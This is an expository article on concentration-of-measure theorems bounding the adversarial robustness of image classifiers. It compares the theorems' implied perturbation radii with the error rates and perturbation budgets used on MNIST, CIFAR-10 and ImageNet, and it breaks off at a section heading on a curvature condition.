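# Concentration-of-measure bounds on adversarial robustness at the error rates of real image classifiers

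## How a small error rate can force errors near most inputs

Concentration-of-measure bounds on adversarial robustness are theorems about classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. They relate how often a classifier errs to how far a typical input is from the nearest error. For some distributions of inputs, a classifier that errs on one input in a hundred must have an error close to almost every input, regardless of its design or training. Researchers began publishing these theorems in 2018 as a possible explanation of adversarial examples. Whether they explain anything about accurate image classifiers depends on numbers that the general theorems don't specify.

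An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration can be too small to see. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, measured how small it can be on 192 networks. They trained one of these, a standard image network called ResNet-50, to sort 400-by-400-pixel food photographs into 30 classes. For nine in ten of the photographs it had labelled correctly, a root-mean-square change of about a third of one brightness level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, was enough to cause an error. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, raised the change needed to about two levels.

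In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked why the average distance from an input to the nearest error is tiny even when a good classifier's errors make up only a tiny share of all inputs. They proposed that in a high-dimensional space, the short distance might follow from a nonzero error rate alone.

### The error set and its expansion

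This section assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, each with one correct label. The error set E contains every input that the classifier labels wrongly. The error rate α, which many papers call risk, is the probability that an input drawn from this distribution falls in E. The errors found on a test are only a sample of E. The full set is much larger and includes photographs that nobody has taken.

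Work on images mostly measures distance from E with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A robustness test fixes a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in that norm.

The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, is E together with every input within distance ε of it. These are the inputs that an adversary with budget ε can turn into errors. Adversarial risk at ε is the probability that a random input lies in E_ε. At ε = 0, this risk is the error rate.

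Suppose the inputs are points on a line one metre long, all equally likely, and the classifier mislabels one centimetre of it. The error rate is 1%. Suppose also that an adversary can move any input by up to two centimetres. If the mislabelled centimetre is at one end of the line, its expansion is three centimetres long and the adversarial risk is 3%. If it is in the middle, it expands on both sides to five centimetres, and the risk is 5%. If it is instead split into ten evenly spaced pieces of one millimetre, each piece expands to 41 millimetres, and the risk is 41%.

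The adversarial risk therefore depends on where the errors lie as well as on the error rate. But the risk is at least 3% for any arrangement of the bad centimetre. This minimum is the value of the concentration function h(α, ε), which is the smallest probability (strictly, the infimum) that the ε-expansion of any set of probability at least α can have. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness that any classifier with error rate at least α could have on a given distribution. It equals 1 − h(α, ε), which is 97% on the line.

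### The basic inequality

All the bounds that start from an error rate rest on an argument of three lines.

1. An input x is at risk exactly when some x′ within distance ε of x lies in E, which is to say when x lies in E_ε.
2. Adversarial risk at ε is therefore the probability of E_ε.
3. E has probability α, so it is one of the sets over which h takes its minimum, and the probability of E_ε is at least h(α, ε).

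Hence the adversarial risk is at least h(α, ε). The argument assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, makes the same point about the version for spheres.

No one can improve the inequality without more information about the classifier. Someone who knew all the correct labels and the slowest-expanding set could write down a classifier that errs on exactly that set, and its adversarial risk would equal h. Finding such a classifier with a learning algorithm may be infeasible, according to the 2019 paper by Mahloujifar and colleagues. The function h is a lower bound, and a real classifier's adversarial risk can be far above it.

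When the error rate is zero, h(0, ε) = 0, so the inequality shows only that adversarial risk is at least zero, which is true of any probability. The error rate is zero if the classifier makes no errors, but also if it errs only on inputs that the distribution never produces, such as photographs with a faint pattern that no camera would record. Those errors may still be very close to ordinary photographs.

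### Why small sets can expand fast

Expanding a compact error set on the line adds only a strip at each edge. In many high-dimensional spaces, expansion can add much more, and strings of bits are the easiest example.

Let an input be a string of 10,000 bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the distance between two strings be the number of bits in which they differ. A random string has about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the most ones, which means roughly 5,117 or more. About half of all strings have at least 5,000 ones, so they are at most 117 flips from an error. An adversary who can flip 117 bits, a little over 1% of the string, therefore raises the adversarial risk from 1% to about 50%. The number of ones usually stays close to 5,000 because chance variations in the bits mostly cancel, but an adversary can choose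 flips that all turn zeros into ones.

An isoperimetric inequality rules out doing better by placing the errors more cleverly. The inequality identifies which sets of a given probability expand least, and for bit strings those sets are balls, such as the set of strings with the most ones. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) used it in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* to show that for strings of n bits, when n is large, fewer than 1.17√n flips always suffice to go from 1% error to 50% adversarial risk, and fewer than 2.34√n to go to 99%. The first bound is 3.7% of the bits in a string of 1,000 and 0.37% in a string of 100,000.

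Spheres behave in the same way. The squares of the n coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. Most of the surface therefore lies within roughly 1/√n of the equator and, by symmetry, of any other equator (Klartag, 2025, *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*). In three dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, it begins at a height of about 0.10, so half of the sphere lies in the cap or within about 0.10 of it. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, no set of the same size expands more slowly than a cap, so errors that cover 1% of this sphere are within about 0.10 of at least half of its points, however they are arranged.

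Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, do not need the exact shape of the slowest-expanding set. They start from a weaker property, that any set with at least half of the probability covers all but a small share δ once it is expanded by some distance b. They prove that any error set E with probability above δ must then cover more than half of the probability once it is expanded by b. If it did not, the inputs farther than b from E would have at least half of the probability, so expanding that set of inputs by b would cover all but δ. Because E has probability above δ, this expansion would include part of E, so some input farther than b from E would also be within b of it, which is a contradiction. Expanding E by b a second time then covers all but δ of the probability.

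The argument covers spheres, Gaussian distributions, cubes and any distribution whose components are independent, though with worse constants than an isoperimetric inequality gives. It requires the error rate to exceed δ. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives this condition as "non-negligible measure" in its survey of earlier results. Whether an accurate classifier's error rate counts as negligible depends on δ, and hence on the distance b.

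In these theorems, a perturbation is small if it is short compared with a typical input. By that standard, 117 flips out of 10,000 is small, but it is almost six times the limit in a test that allows only 20.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The basic inequality concerns inputs near E, but most robustness tests on images measure something slightly different. Here f(x) is the classifier's answer on x, c(x) is the correct label, and x′ is an altered version of x. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three conditions under which x′ counts as an adversarial example.

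| Definition | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer on the altered input is wrong for the altered input |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The answer has changed |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer on the altered input is wrong for the original |

If no change within the budget alters the correct label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance conditions are the same. If the classifier also labels x correctly, the prediction-change condition is equivalent to them. For an accurate image classifier and changes that a person can't see, both assumptions nearly hold, so the choice among the three conditions hardly matters.

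The choice of definition can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose the correct answer for a bit string is "yes" when ten particular bits are all on, but a classifier has learned too strict a rule and answers "yes" only when those ten and ninety others are on. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, changing the classifier's answer takes 50 flips on average, so it looks robust under prediction change. Yet reaching an error takes at most eleven flips, because switching on the ten bits that matter makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar construction, in which inputs lie on two concentric spheres, the label records which sphere, and the classifier ignores some of the coordinates. Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored coordinates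 changes its correct label but not the classifier's answer.

For a perfect classifier, the definitions disagree in the opposite direction. It has no error region, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget. But a perturbation can push an input across a nearby true class boundary, and both of the other definitions count the result as an adversarial example.

Robustness tests usually compare the classifier's answer on the attacked image with the label of the original. A theorem about error regions therefore predicts failures on these tests only when the perturbation budget is too small to change what an image shows. At a large enough radius, the error near a cat photograph may be a clear photograph of a dog that the classifier mislabels. The theorem still holds at that radius, but it no longer describes the kind of adversarial example that worried people.

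### When a true bound gives no information

Mathematicians call a bound vacuous when it is true but excludes nothing, such as the bound that a probability is at least −3. Here we use the word slightly more broadly, for any true lower bound on adversarial risk that barely exceeds the error rate at the perturbation budget in use.

The implied radius is the perturbation size at which a bound guarantees that at least half of all inputs are within reach of an error. For strings of 10,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, it is about 117 flips. If a test allows fewer flips, the theorem does not imply that most inputs will fail.

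The bound can still be informative when the implied radius exceeds the budget, so the risk forced at the budget matters as well as the radius. With a budget of 80 flips, the same calculation forces an adversarial risk of about 23%. At 20 flips the forced risk is 2.7%. At two flips it is 1.1%, barely above the classifier's existing 1% error rate, so the bound adds almost nothing.

Both calculations assume that the inputs are random bit strings, but photographs are not, and they are not spread evenly over a sphere either. If the distribution of images is less concentrated than the one in the theorem, its h is lower, and the computed radius and risk don't apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a similar problem with the assumptions of a related theorem, which works from the sizes of classes and needs a limit on how densely the images of a class are packed. In their three image collections,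 the estimated density grew at least exponentially with the number of pixel values. When they put the estimates into the formula, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example was below zero.

When a bound is vacuous, there may still be errors near most images, but something other than the error rate has to explain them. On the same collections, the attacks succeeded at every resolution. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed fell by a factor of about six to more than twenty as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The total Euclidean length of the change rose, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels.

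For image classifiers with error rates of a few per cent or less, one needs to know how the implied radius compares with the perturbation budgets used in robustness tests, how far h(α, ε) exceeds α at those budgets, and whether images are concentrated enough for either figure to apply. One can also fix the budget and calculate the minimum error rate at which the theorems guarantee that half of all images lie within that distance of an error.

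## The error rates and perturbation budgets of current image classifiers

Researchers usually test robustness on one of three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and its test set also has 10,000 pictures. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. Its test labels aren't public, so researchers report accuracy on a validation set of 50,000 photographs.

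### Standard classifiers

Standard training aims only at accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. On MNIST, the best published accuracy is 99.91%, or nine errors in the test set, from an ensemble of networks, according to *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026). The same paper puts human error at about 0.2%, or 20 images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports 99.36% accuracy for a single small network, an error rate of 0.64%.

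For the other two datasets, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gathered accuracies from public leaderboards. On CIFAR-10, the best entry has an error rate of 0.5% and the median entry 1.1%. On ImageNet, the best has 9% and the median 17.4%. The best results date from 2020 for CIFAR-10 and 2022 for ImageNet, and Bunzel lists none better from later years.

The lowest error rates on the three collections range from 0.09% to 9%, a factor of 100. These rates apply only to clean images. The same classifiers err more often on images with added noise, which follow a different distribution.

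### What the budgets allow

A stored image is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with one per pixel in grey-scale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) in colour. Researchers divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR-10, lets an adversary raise or lower each number by at most 8. Each of the three values in a mid-grey pixel, for example, can move from 128 to anywhere between 120 and 136. This changes the pixel's shade only slightly, but the adversary can alter all 1,024 pixels at once and choose the direction separately for each of the 3,072 numbers.

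The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation of that size changes each of the image's 3,072 values by 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly, but it can also move a single value by half of the full range, which the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change by eight levels, which gives a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither budget contains the other, so a bound in one norm must be converted before it can be compared with a test in the other.

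On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, which lets each color value change by up to four 8-bit levels. But a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels has 150,528 values, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach 6.1.

The MNIST budget is far larger, at 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 76 grey levels. A person can easily see such a change, but the digit stays legible because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't move these pixels past mid-grey. Rounding every pixel to black or white would therefore remove most of the perturbation.

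These sizes are conventions. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses three of them in its public ranking of robust classifiers: 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet. It started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes because these were among the most studied. Entries to the ranking must use the same sizes. The ranking does not include MNIST, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still tests on it at 0.3, and also at 0.1, to match earlier work.

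### Adversarially trained classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly after an attack within the budget. Robust error is the remaining share, including images that the classifier mislabels without an attack. Most of the figures below come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

Standard classifiers have almost no robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and a standard ImageNet network with 76.52%, and both score 0.00% under attack. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* reports 0.29% robust accuracy for a small MNIST network with 99.36% clean accuracy.

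Adversarial training changes this a great deal. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ budget has an error rate of 6.32% and a robust error of 26.29%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this 2024 network first in June 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ2 budget has an error rate of 4.46% and a robust error of 15.03%. The leading ImageNet network has an error rate of 21.38% and a robust error of 40.32%.

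Melis and colleagues report that an adversarially trained MNIST network has an error rate of 0.57% and a robust error of 6.17% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. They trained a second network so that a program could prove its answers stable. This network misclassifies 1.15% of clean images and 5.36% of attacked ones.

Robust classifiers make more errors on clean images than standard ones do. Bunzel compared them with standard networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 8.5 on ImageNet. Combining a standard network with a robust one can recover part of this loss. One such hybrid in the RobustBench tables has a clean error rate of 4.81% on CIFAR-10, but its robust error rate is 30.29%.

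*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) assumed error rates of 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10 in its measurements. The robust networks have error rates close to these, while those of the best standard classifiers are about ten times lower.

The standard CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench tables has an error rate of 5.22%, and the first-ranked robust one has an error rate of 6.32%. At the same budget, the attacks succeed against the standard network on every image and against the robust network on about one in four. The concentration function h(α, ε) never decreases as α increases, so any lower bound on adversarial risk built from it is at least as high for the robust network as for the standard one. The difference in error rate therefore doesn't explain why the robust network is harder to attack.

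The measured robust error is a minimum for the images tested, because an attack's failure does not show that every other attack would fail. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one network tested on 1,000 ImageNet images kept 48.4% accuracy under the gradient attack PGD100 but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks can lower accuracy further. For one CIFAR-10 network, Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, while Croce and colleagues, who also accept results from attacks designed for a particular network, list 73.10%.

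A proof can set a maximum on a network's robust error. For the second MNIST network of Melis and colleagues, a verification program proved that the network classifies 93.98% of the 10,000 test images correctly under every change within the budget. Its true robust error on the test set is therefore between 5.36% and 6.02%. Their ordinary adversarially trained network has no useful maximum, because the program could not verify any of the first ten images within its time limit of 1,000 seconds each.

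### Wrong labels in the test sets

The error rate α in the theorems is the fraction of answers that are wrong, but tests measure the fraction that differ from the recorded labels, and some labels are wrong. If a picture of a 7 is labelled 1, a classifier that correctly answers 7 is counted as wrong, and one that has learned the labellers' mistake and answers 1 is counted as right.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) measured how common label errors are. An algorithm flagged 100 suspicious labels in the MNIST test set and 275 in the CIFAR-10 test set, and paid workers checked each one. They confirmed 15 errors in MNIST (0.15% of the test set) and 54 in CIFAR-10 (0.54%). Nobody checked the other images, so there may be more errors.

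These rates are not negligible compared with the error rates of the best classifiers. The MNIST ensemble disagrees with nine labels, so if 15 labels are wrong, it must agree with at least six of the wrong ones. More generally, suppose a classifier disagrees with a share m of the labels and a share λ of the labels is wrong. An answer can only be wrong if it differs from the label or the label is wrong, so the true error rate on the test set is at most m + λ. By similar reasoning, it is at least |m − λ|. The true error rate is therefore between 0.06% and 0.24% for the MNIST ensemble, and between 0.04% and 1.04% for the best CIFAR-10 classifier, where m is 0.5% and λ is 0.54%. Any label errors that the algorithm missed would raise both ends of each range.

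ImageNet's labels are much worse. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites earlier estimates of 6% wrong labels in the validation set and 12% in a subset of mostly wild animals. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and put the error rate for the whole set at about 12%. The original label is not among the valid ones for 8.3% of the images, and another 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

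They also found that a third of the images have more than one correct label, for instance a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. This conflicts with the basic inequality's assumption that each input has one correct label. Volkov and colleagues fix this by accepting any valid label and counting an error only when the classifier's answer is none of them. The error set is then well defined again, at least for images that show something from one of the classes.

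The new labels barely change the error rate of EVA-02, the most accurate model tested, which goes from 8.67% to 8.62% on the 48,114 images that have a valid label. But the reported accuracies for each group of images show that EVA-02 errs on 3.2% of those whose original label was valid and 66% of those whose original label was not. The second group makes up under a tenth of the images but accounts for two thirds of all the model's errors. EVA-02 gave the original label on at least a third of these images.

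Some of these images are hard, and every model in the comparison does badly on them. But EVA-02 also seems to have learned some of the mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which it was trained on. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that depends less on such labels, gains five points of accuracy from the relabelling. So the error rate of a leading ImageNet classifier is about 9% on all the images with a valid label, and about 3% on those whose original label was correct.

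### What a finite test can show

Even with perfect labels, a test set is only a sample. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on N randomly drawn images is (1 − p)^N. When it makes none, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 test images, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is 0.03%. For 50,000 images, the limit is 0.006%. The best MNIST classifier makes nine errors, which puts its upper limit at about 0.16%. These limits assume that nobody chose the classifier for its score on the same images. Leaderboard records break that assumption because each is the best of many attempts on the same test set, and some of its margin is probably luck.

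The difference between an error rate of 0.03% and one of zero matters for the theorems. For random strings of 10,000 bits, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.03% increases the implied radius only from about 117 flips to about 172, but at exactly zero the basic inequality gives no guarantee. A perfect score on 10,000 images is consistent with either rate.

Label errors would limit the value of a larger test set. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, a classifier would need to make no errors on three million images. At MNIST's rate of label errors, about 4,500 of those images would be mislabelled. Someone would have to recheck every image on which the classifier and the label disagreed, and would still miss the cases where both were wrong in the same way.

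The table lists the error rates and perturbation budgets. In each row, the "robust model" columns describe a single network, and the robust errors are those that attacks have found. Clean error on ImageNet is measured against the original labels.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean error, best standard model | Clean error, robust model | Robust error, robust model | Wrong test labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
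| MNIST (adversarially trained) | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.57% | 6.17% | 0.15% |
| MNIST (trained for provable stability) | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.09% | 1.15% | 5.36% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.50% | 6.32% | 26.29% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.50% | 4.46% | 15.03% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 9.00% | 21.38% | 40.32% | about 12% |

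## What the theorems imply in numbers

Comparing a bound with these budgets requires a numerical value of h(α, ε), which depends on the distribution of inputs. Gaussian data are the easiest place to start because h has an exact formula for them.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Suppose an input is a list of n numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. From here on, "spread" means standard deviation. For such data and the ℓ2 norm,

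h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 falls below t, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−2) is about 2.3%. The inverse, Φ⁻¹(α), is the point with probability α below it, so Φ⁻¹(2.3%) is about −2. The last term, ε/σ, is the perturbation budget in units of the spread σ.

The formula comes from half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier errs exactly when the first number in the list is more than 2.33σ below its mean, which happens for 1% of inputs. The shortest path to an error is perpendicular to the boundary, so a budget of ε has the same effect as moving the boundary by ε toward the mean. The adversarial risk is then Φ(−2.33 + ε/σ).

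The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the theorem that no set expands less than a half-space of the same probability. Sudakov and Tsirelson published it in 1974, and Borell proved it independently in 1975. Dividing a classifier's errors between two half-spaces therefore increases the adversarial risk. With a 1% error rate and a budget of 2σ, the risk is 37% if all the errors are at one end of the bell curve and 56% if half are at each end.

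Since Φ(0) is one half, h reaches one half when Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ = 0, so the implied radius is −σΦ⁻¹(α). This is 1.64σ at an error rate of 5%, 2.33σ at 1%, 3.09σ at 0.1% and 4.75σ at one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the radius, because the tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). The point t that cuts off a tail of probability α therefore grows like √(2 ln(1/α)) as α shrinks.

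For a fixed perturbation budget ε, at least half of all inputs lie within ε of an error if the error rate α is at least Φ(−ε/σ).

### Independent pixels

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If each varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, two standard deviations on either side cover the range from black to white, and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 equals 2σ. The figures below for this case and for correlated pixels are illustrative calculations from the formula, not published results.

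At an error rate of 5%, the formula gives Φ(−1.64 + 2), an adversarial risk of about 64%. The forced risk is 50% at an error rate of 2.3%, 37% at 1%, 14% at 0.1%, and 4% at 0.01%. Although the implied radius hardly grows as errors become rarer, the risk forced at a fixed budget falls quickly. The bound is still far from vacuous at an error rate of 0.01%, since the forced risk is more than 400 times that rate.

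If CIFAR-10 were as concentrated as independent pixels, the theorem would force a risk of at least 28% on the best standard classifier, whose error rate is 0.5%, and at least 62% on the leading robust network for this budget, whose error rate is 4.46%. Attacks on the robust network succeed on only 15.03% of test images. Attacks can miss vulnerable images, but at a risk of 62% they would have to miss three quarters of them. More likely, CIFAR-10 is much less concentrated than independent pixels.

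The ℓ∞ norm gives a very different answer even if the pixels are independent. Prescott and colleagues show that the same formula holds, with ε now the ℓ∞ budget, and that the slowest-expanding set is a half-space that depends on a single value. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ε/σ is only 0.13, and an error rate of 5% forces a risk of just 6.4%. The forced risk is this low even though the ℓ∞ budget allows changes of greater Euclidean length than the ℓ2 budget does. If all the errors depend on how dark one value is, the adversary can move that value by only eight levels, and changing the other 3,071 doesn't help.

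Correlations between pixels can't strengthen the ℓ∞ bound, because the set of images in which one particular value is very dark expands at the same rate however that value is related to its neighbours. For any Gaussian model in which some value has a spread of at least 0.25, a 5% error rate implies a lower bound on adversarial error of at most 6.4%. The leading robust network under this budget has an error rate of 6.32%, which implies a lower bound of at most 8.0%. Attacks succeed on 26.29% of images, so most of the network's measured vulnerability would need another explanation.

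### Correlated pixels

In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and some pictures are lighter overall than others. The covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of pixel values varies together. Its eigenvectors, called principal components, are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. If pixels were independent with equal variances, all the eigenvalues would be equal. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) computes the eigenvalues for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. From the 11th largest to the 200th, they fall by a factor of about 50, following a power law with exponent −1.35.

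Prescott and colleagues extended the isoperimetric inequality to correlated Gaussian data. For the ℓ2 norm, their result is

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ_max),

where σ_max is the spread along the widest direction, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

The proof rescales the data so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Rescaling doesn't change any probabilities, and the original inequality applies to the rescaled data. A step of length η in the rescaled space corresponds to a step of at most ησ_max between real inputs, so a budget of ε allows every rescaled step of length up to ε/σ_max. This gives the formula as a lower bound. A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of largest standard deviation attains the bound exactly.

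Images vary most along a direction that runs roughly from dark to light, so the slowest-expanding error set is something like the darkest 5% of images. An adversary can do little against a classifier that fails only on those images, because making a typical image that dark means changing almost every pixel by a lot.

We take σ_max, the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 along its widest direction, to be 8. If each of the 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 3,072 × 0.25², or 192, and the first principal component would account for a third of it. This is probably a little high. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports that in another collection of images, cropped to single objects, the first component separates dark pictures from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The same share in CIFAR-10 would make σ_max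 6.8. For CIFAR-10 itself, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that the first 16 components together explain about 72% of the variance. The largest of them must explain at least the average share, 4.5%, so σ_max is at least 2.9.

The table compares independent pixels with correlated ones at σ_max = 8. "Forced risk" is the adversarial risk that the formula guarantees at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

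| Error rate | Implied radius, independent | Forced risk, independent | Implied radius, correlated | Forced risk, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.41 | 64% | 13.2 | 5.7% |
| 1% | 0.58 | 37% | 18.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 14% | 24.7 | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 0.93 | 4% | 29.8 | 0.013% |
| 0.0001% | 1.19 | 0.3% | 38.0 | 0.00014% |

With correlated pixels and a 1% error rate, the theorem guarantees that half of all images are within 18.6 of an error, which is 37 times the budget. Two unrelated pictures from this distribution are typically about 19.6 apart (the square root of twice the total variance), so a change of 18.6 is nearly enough to replace one picture with another.

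A higher error rate doesn't help. The excess of the forced risk over the error rate is Φ(t + ε/σ_max) − Φ(t), where t = Φ⁻¹(α). This is the area under the bell curve above an interval of length ε/σ_max. The curve is highest at zero, so the area is largest when the interval is centred there, and the excess can never exceed

2Φ(ε/2σ_max) − 1.

At σ_max = 8 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, the bound adds at most about 2.5 percentage points to the error rate, whatever that rate is. A classifier would have to be wrong on 47.5% of images before the theorem guaranteed that half of all images were within the budget of an error.

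This conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of σ_max = 8. At the lower limit of 2.9, a 5% error rate forces a risk of 7.0%, and the forced risk exceeds the error rate by at most about seven points at any error rate. σ_max would have to be below about 0.30 for a 5% error rate to put half of all images at risk, and below 0.19 for the best standard classifier's 0.5% error rate to do so. The spread of the data therefore matters far more than the error rate. Going from independent to correlated pixels at 5% error lowers the forced risk from 64% to 5.7%. With independent pixels, the error rate would have to fall about 300-fold, to roughly 0.02%, to lower the forced risk as much.

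Images aren't Gaussian, so these figures are a guide to scale, not a measurement of h for CIFAR-10. A real classifier can also be much more fragile than the bound requires, because CIFAR-10 images vary little in many directions, and errors that lie along one of these directions can be very close to typical images. Prach and Lampert found that a network can classify CIFAR-10 accurately from directions that contain only a tiny part of the variance. A small perturbation can erase what such a network relies on, even when its error rate is low.

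### Lévy families and independent coordinates

Could a different theorem do better? Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody's 2018 result, which expands the error set twice, applies to any concentrated distribution. They get explicit distances for normal Lévy families, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. These are sequences of distributions in more and more dimensions n, with distances usually scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart. Expanding any set that holds half of the probability by a distance b must leave out at most

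k₁ e^(−k₂b²n),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that don't depend on n. Random rotations and random orderings of a list are among the examples.

The error rate must exceed this share, so setting the two equal and solving for b gives an implied radius of

√(ln(k₁/α) / (k₂n)).

The adversary needs a further distance of √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)) to cover all but a share γ of the inputs. The total distance again depends on the error rate only through the square root of a logarithm, and it scales with the dimension as 1/√n.

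For inputs with n independent coordinates, let distance be the share of coordinates that differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues quote an inequality due to Talagrand that then gives k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1. With 3,072 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the implied radius is √(ln 200 / 3,072), which is 4.2% of the coordinates, or about 128 of them.

A standard argument lowers this to about 117. Let f(x) be the number of coordinates that an adversary must change to turn x into an error, and let a be its average. Changing one coordinate changes f by at most one, so by McDiarmid's inequality, f falls b or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2b²/n). But f is zero, and therefore below its average by a, on the 1% of inputs that are already errors. So 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and a is at most 84. The same inequality applies above the average, where f exceeds a by 33 or more for at most half of the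 inputs. At least half are therefore within 84 + 33 = 117 changes of an error.

For fair random bits, the bound is smaller because the slowest-expanding sets are known exactly. The formula that Diochnos and colleagues derived for large n, 1.17√n, gives about 65 changes, and their guarantee for every n, 1.52√n, gives about 85. Knowing more about the distribution can thus nearly halve the general bound. Lowering the error rate makes less difference. Even at one error in a million, the general bound is about 178 changes.

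The 117 changed values are only 3.8% of the picture's 3,072, but each can change a lot because the theorem lets the adversary replace it with any other value. If the values have a spread of 0.25 and the replacements are unrelated to the originals, each value typically changes by about 0.35, and the 117 changes together have a Euclidean length of about 3.8. That is nearly eight times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and many of the individual changes are more than ten times the ℓ∞ budget.

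Independence is also a strong assumption. Each coordinate in the theorem can be a block of pixels, so one can treat a 32-by-32 image as 16 independent blocks, each eight pixels square. With n = 16, the same calculation gives 8.4 blocks, more than half of the image. Real blocks aren't independent either, but the example shows that n has to be the number of parts of an image that vary independently, rather than the number of pixels. Diochnos and colleagues noted that these theorems do not cover the distributions that produce images.

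### Dohmatob's curvature condition

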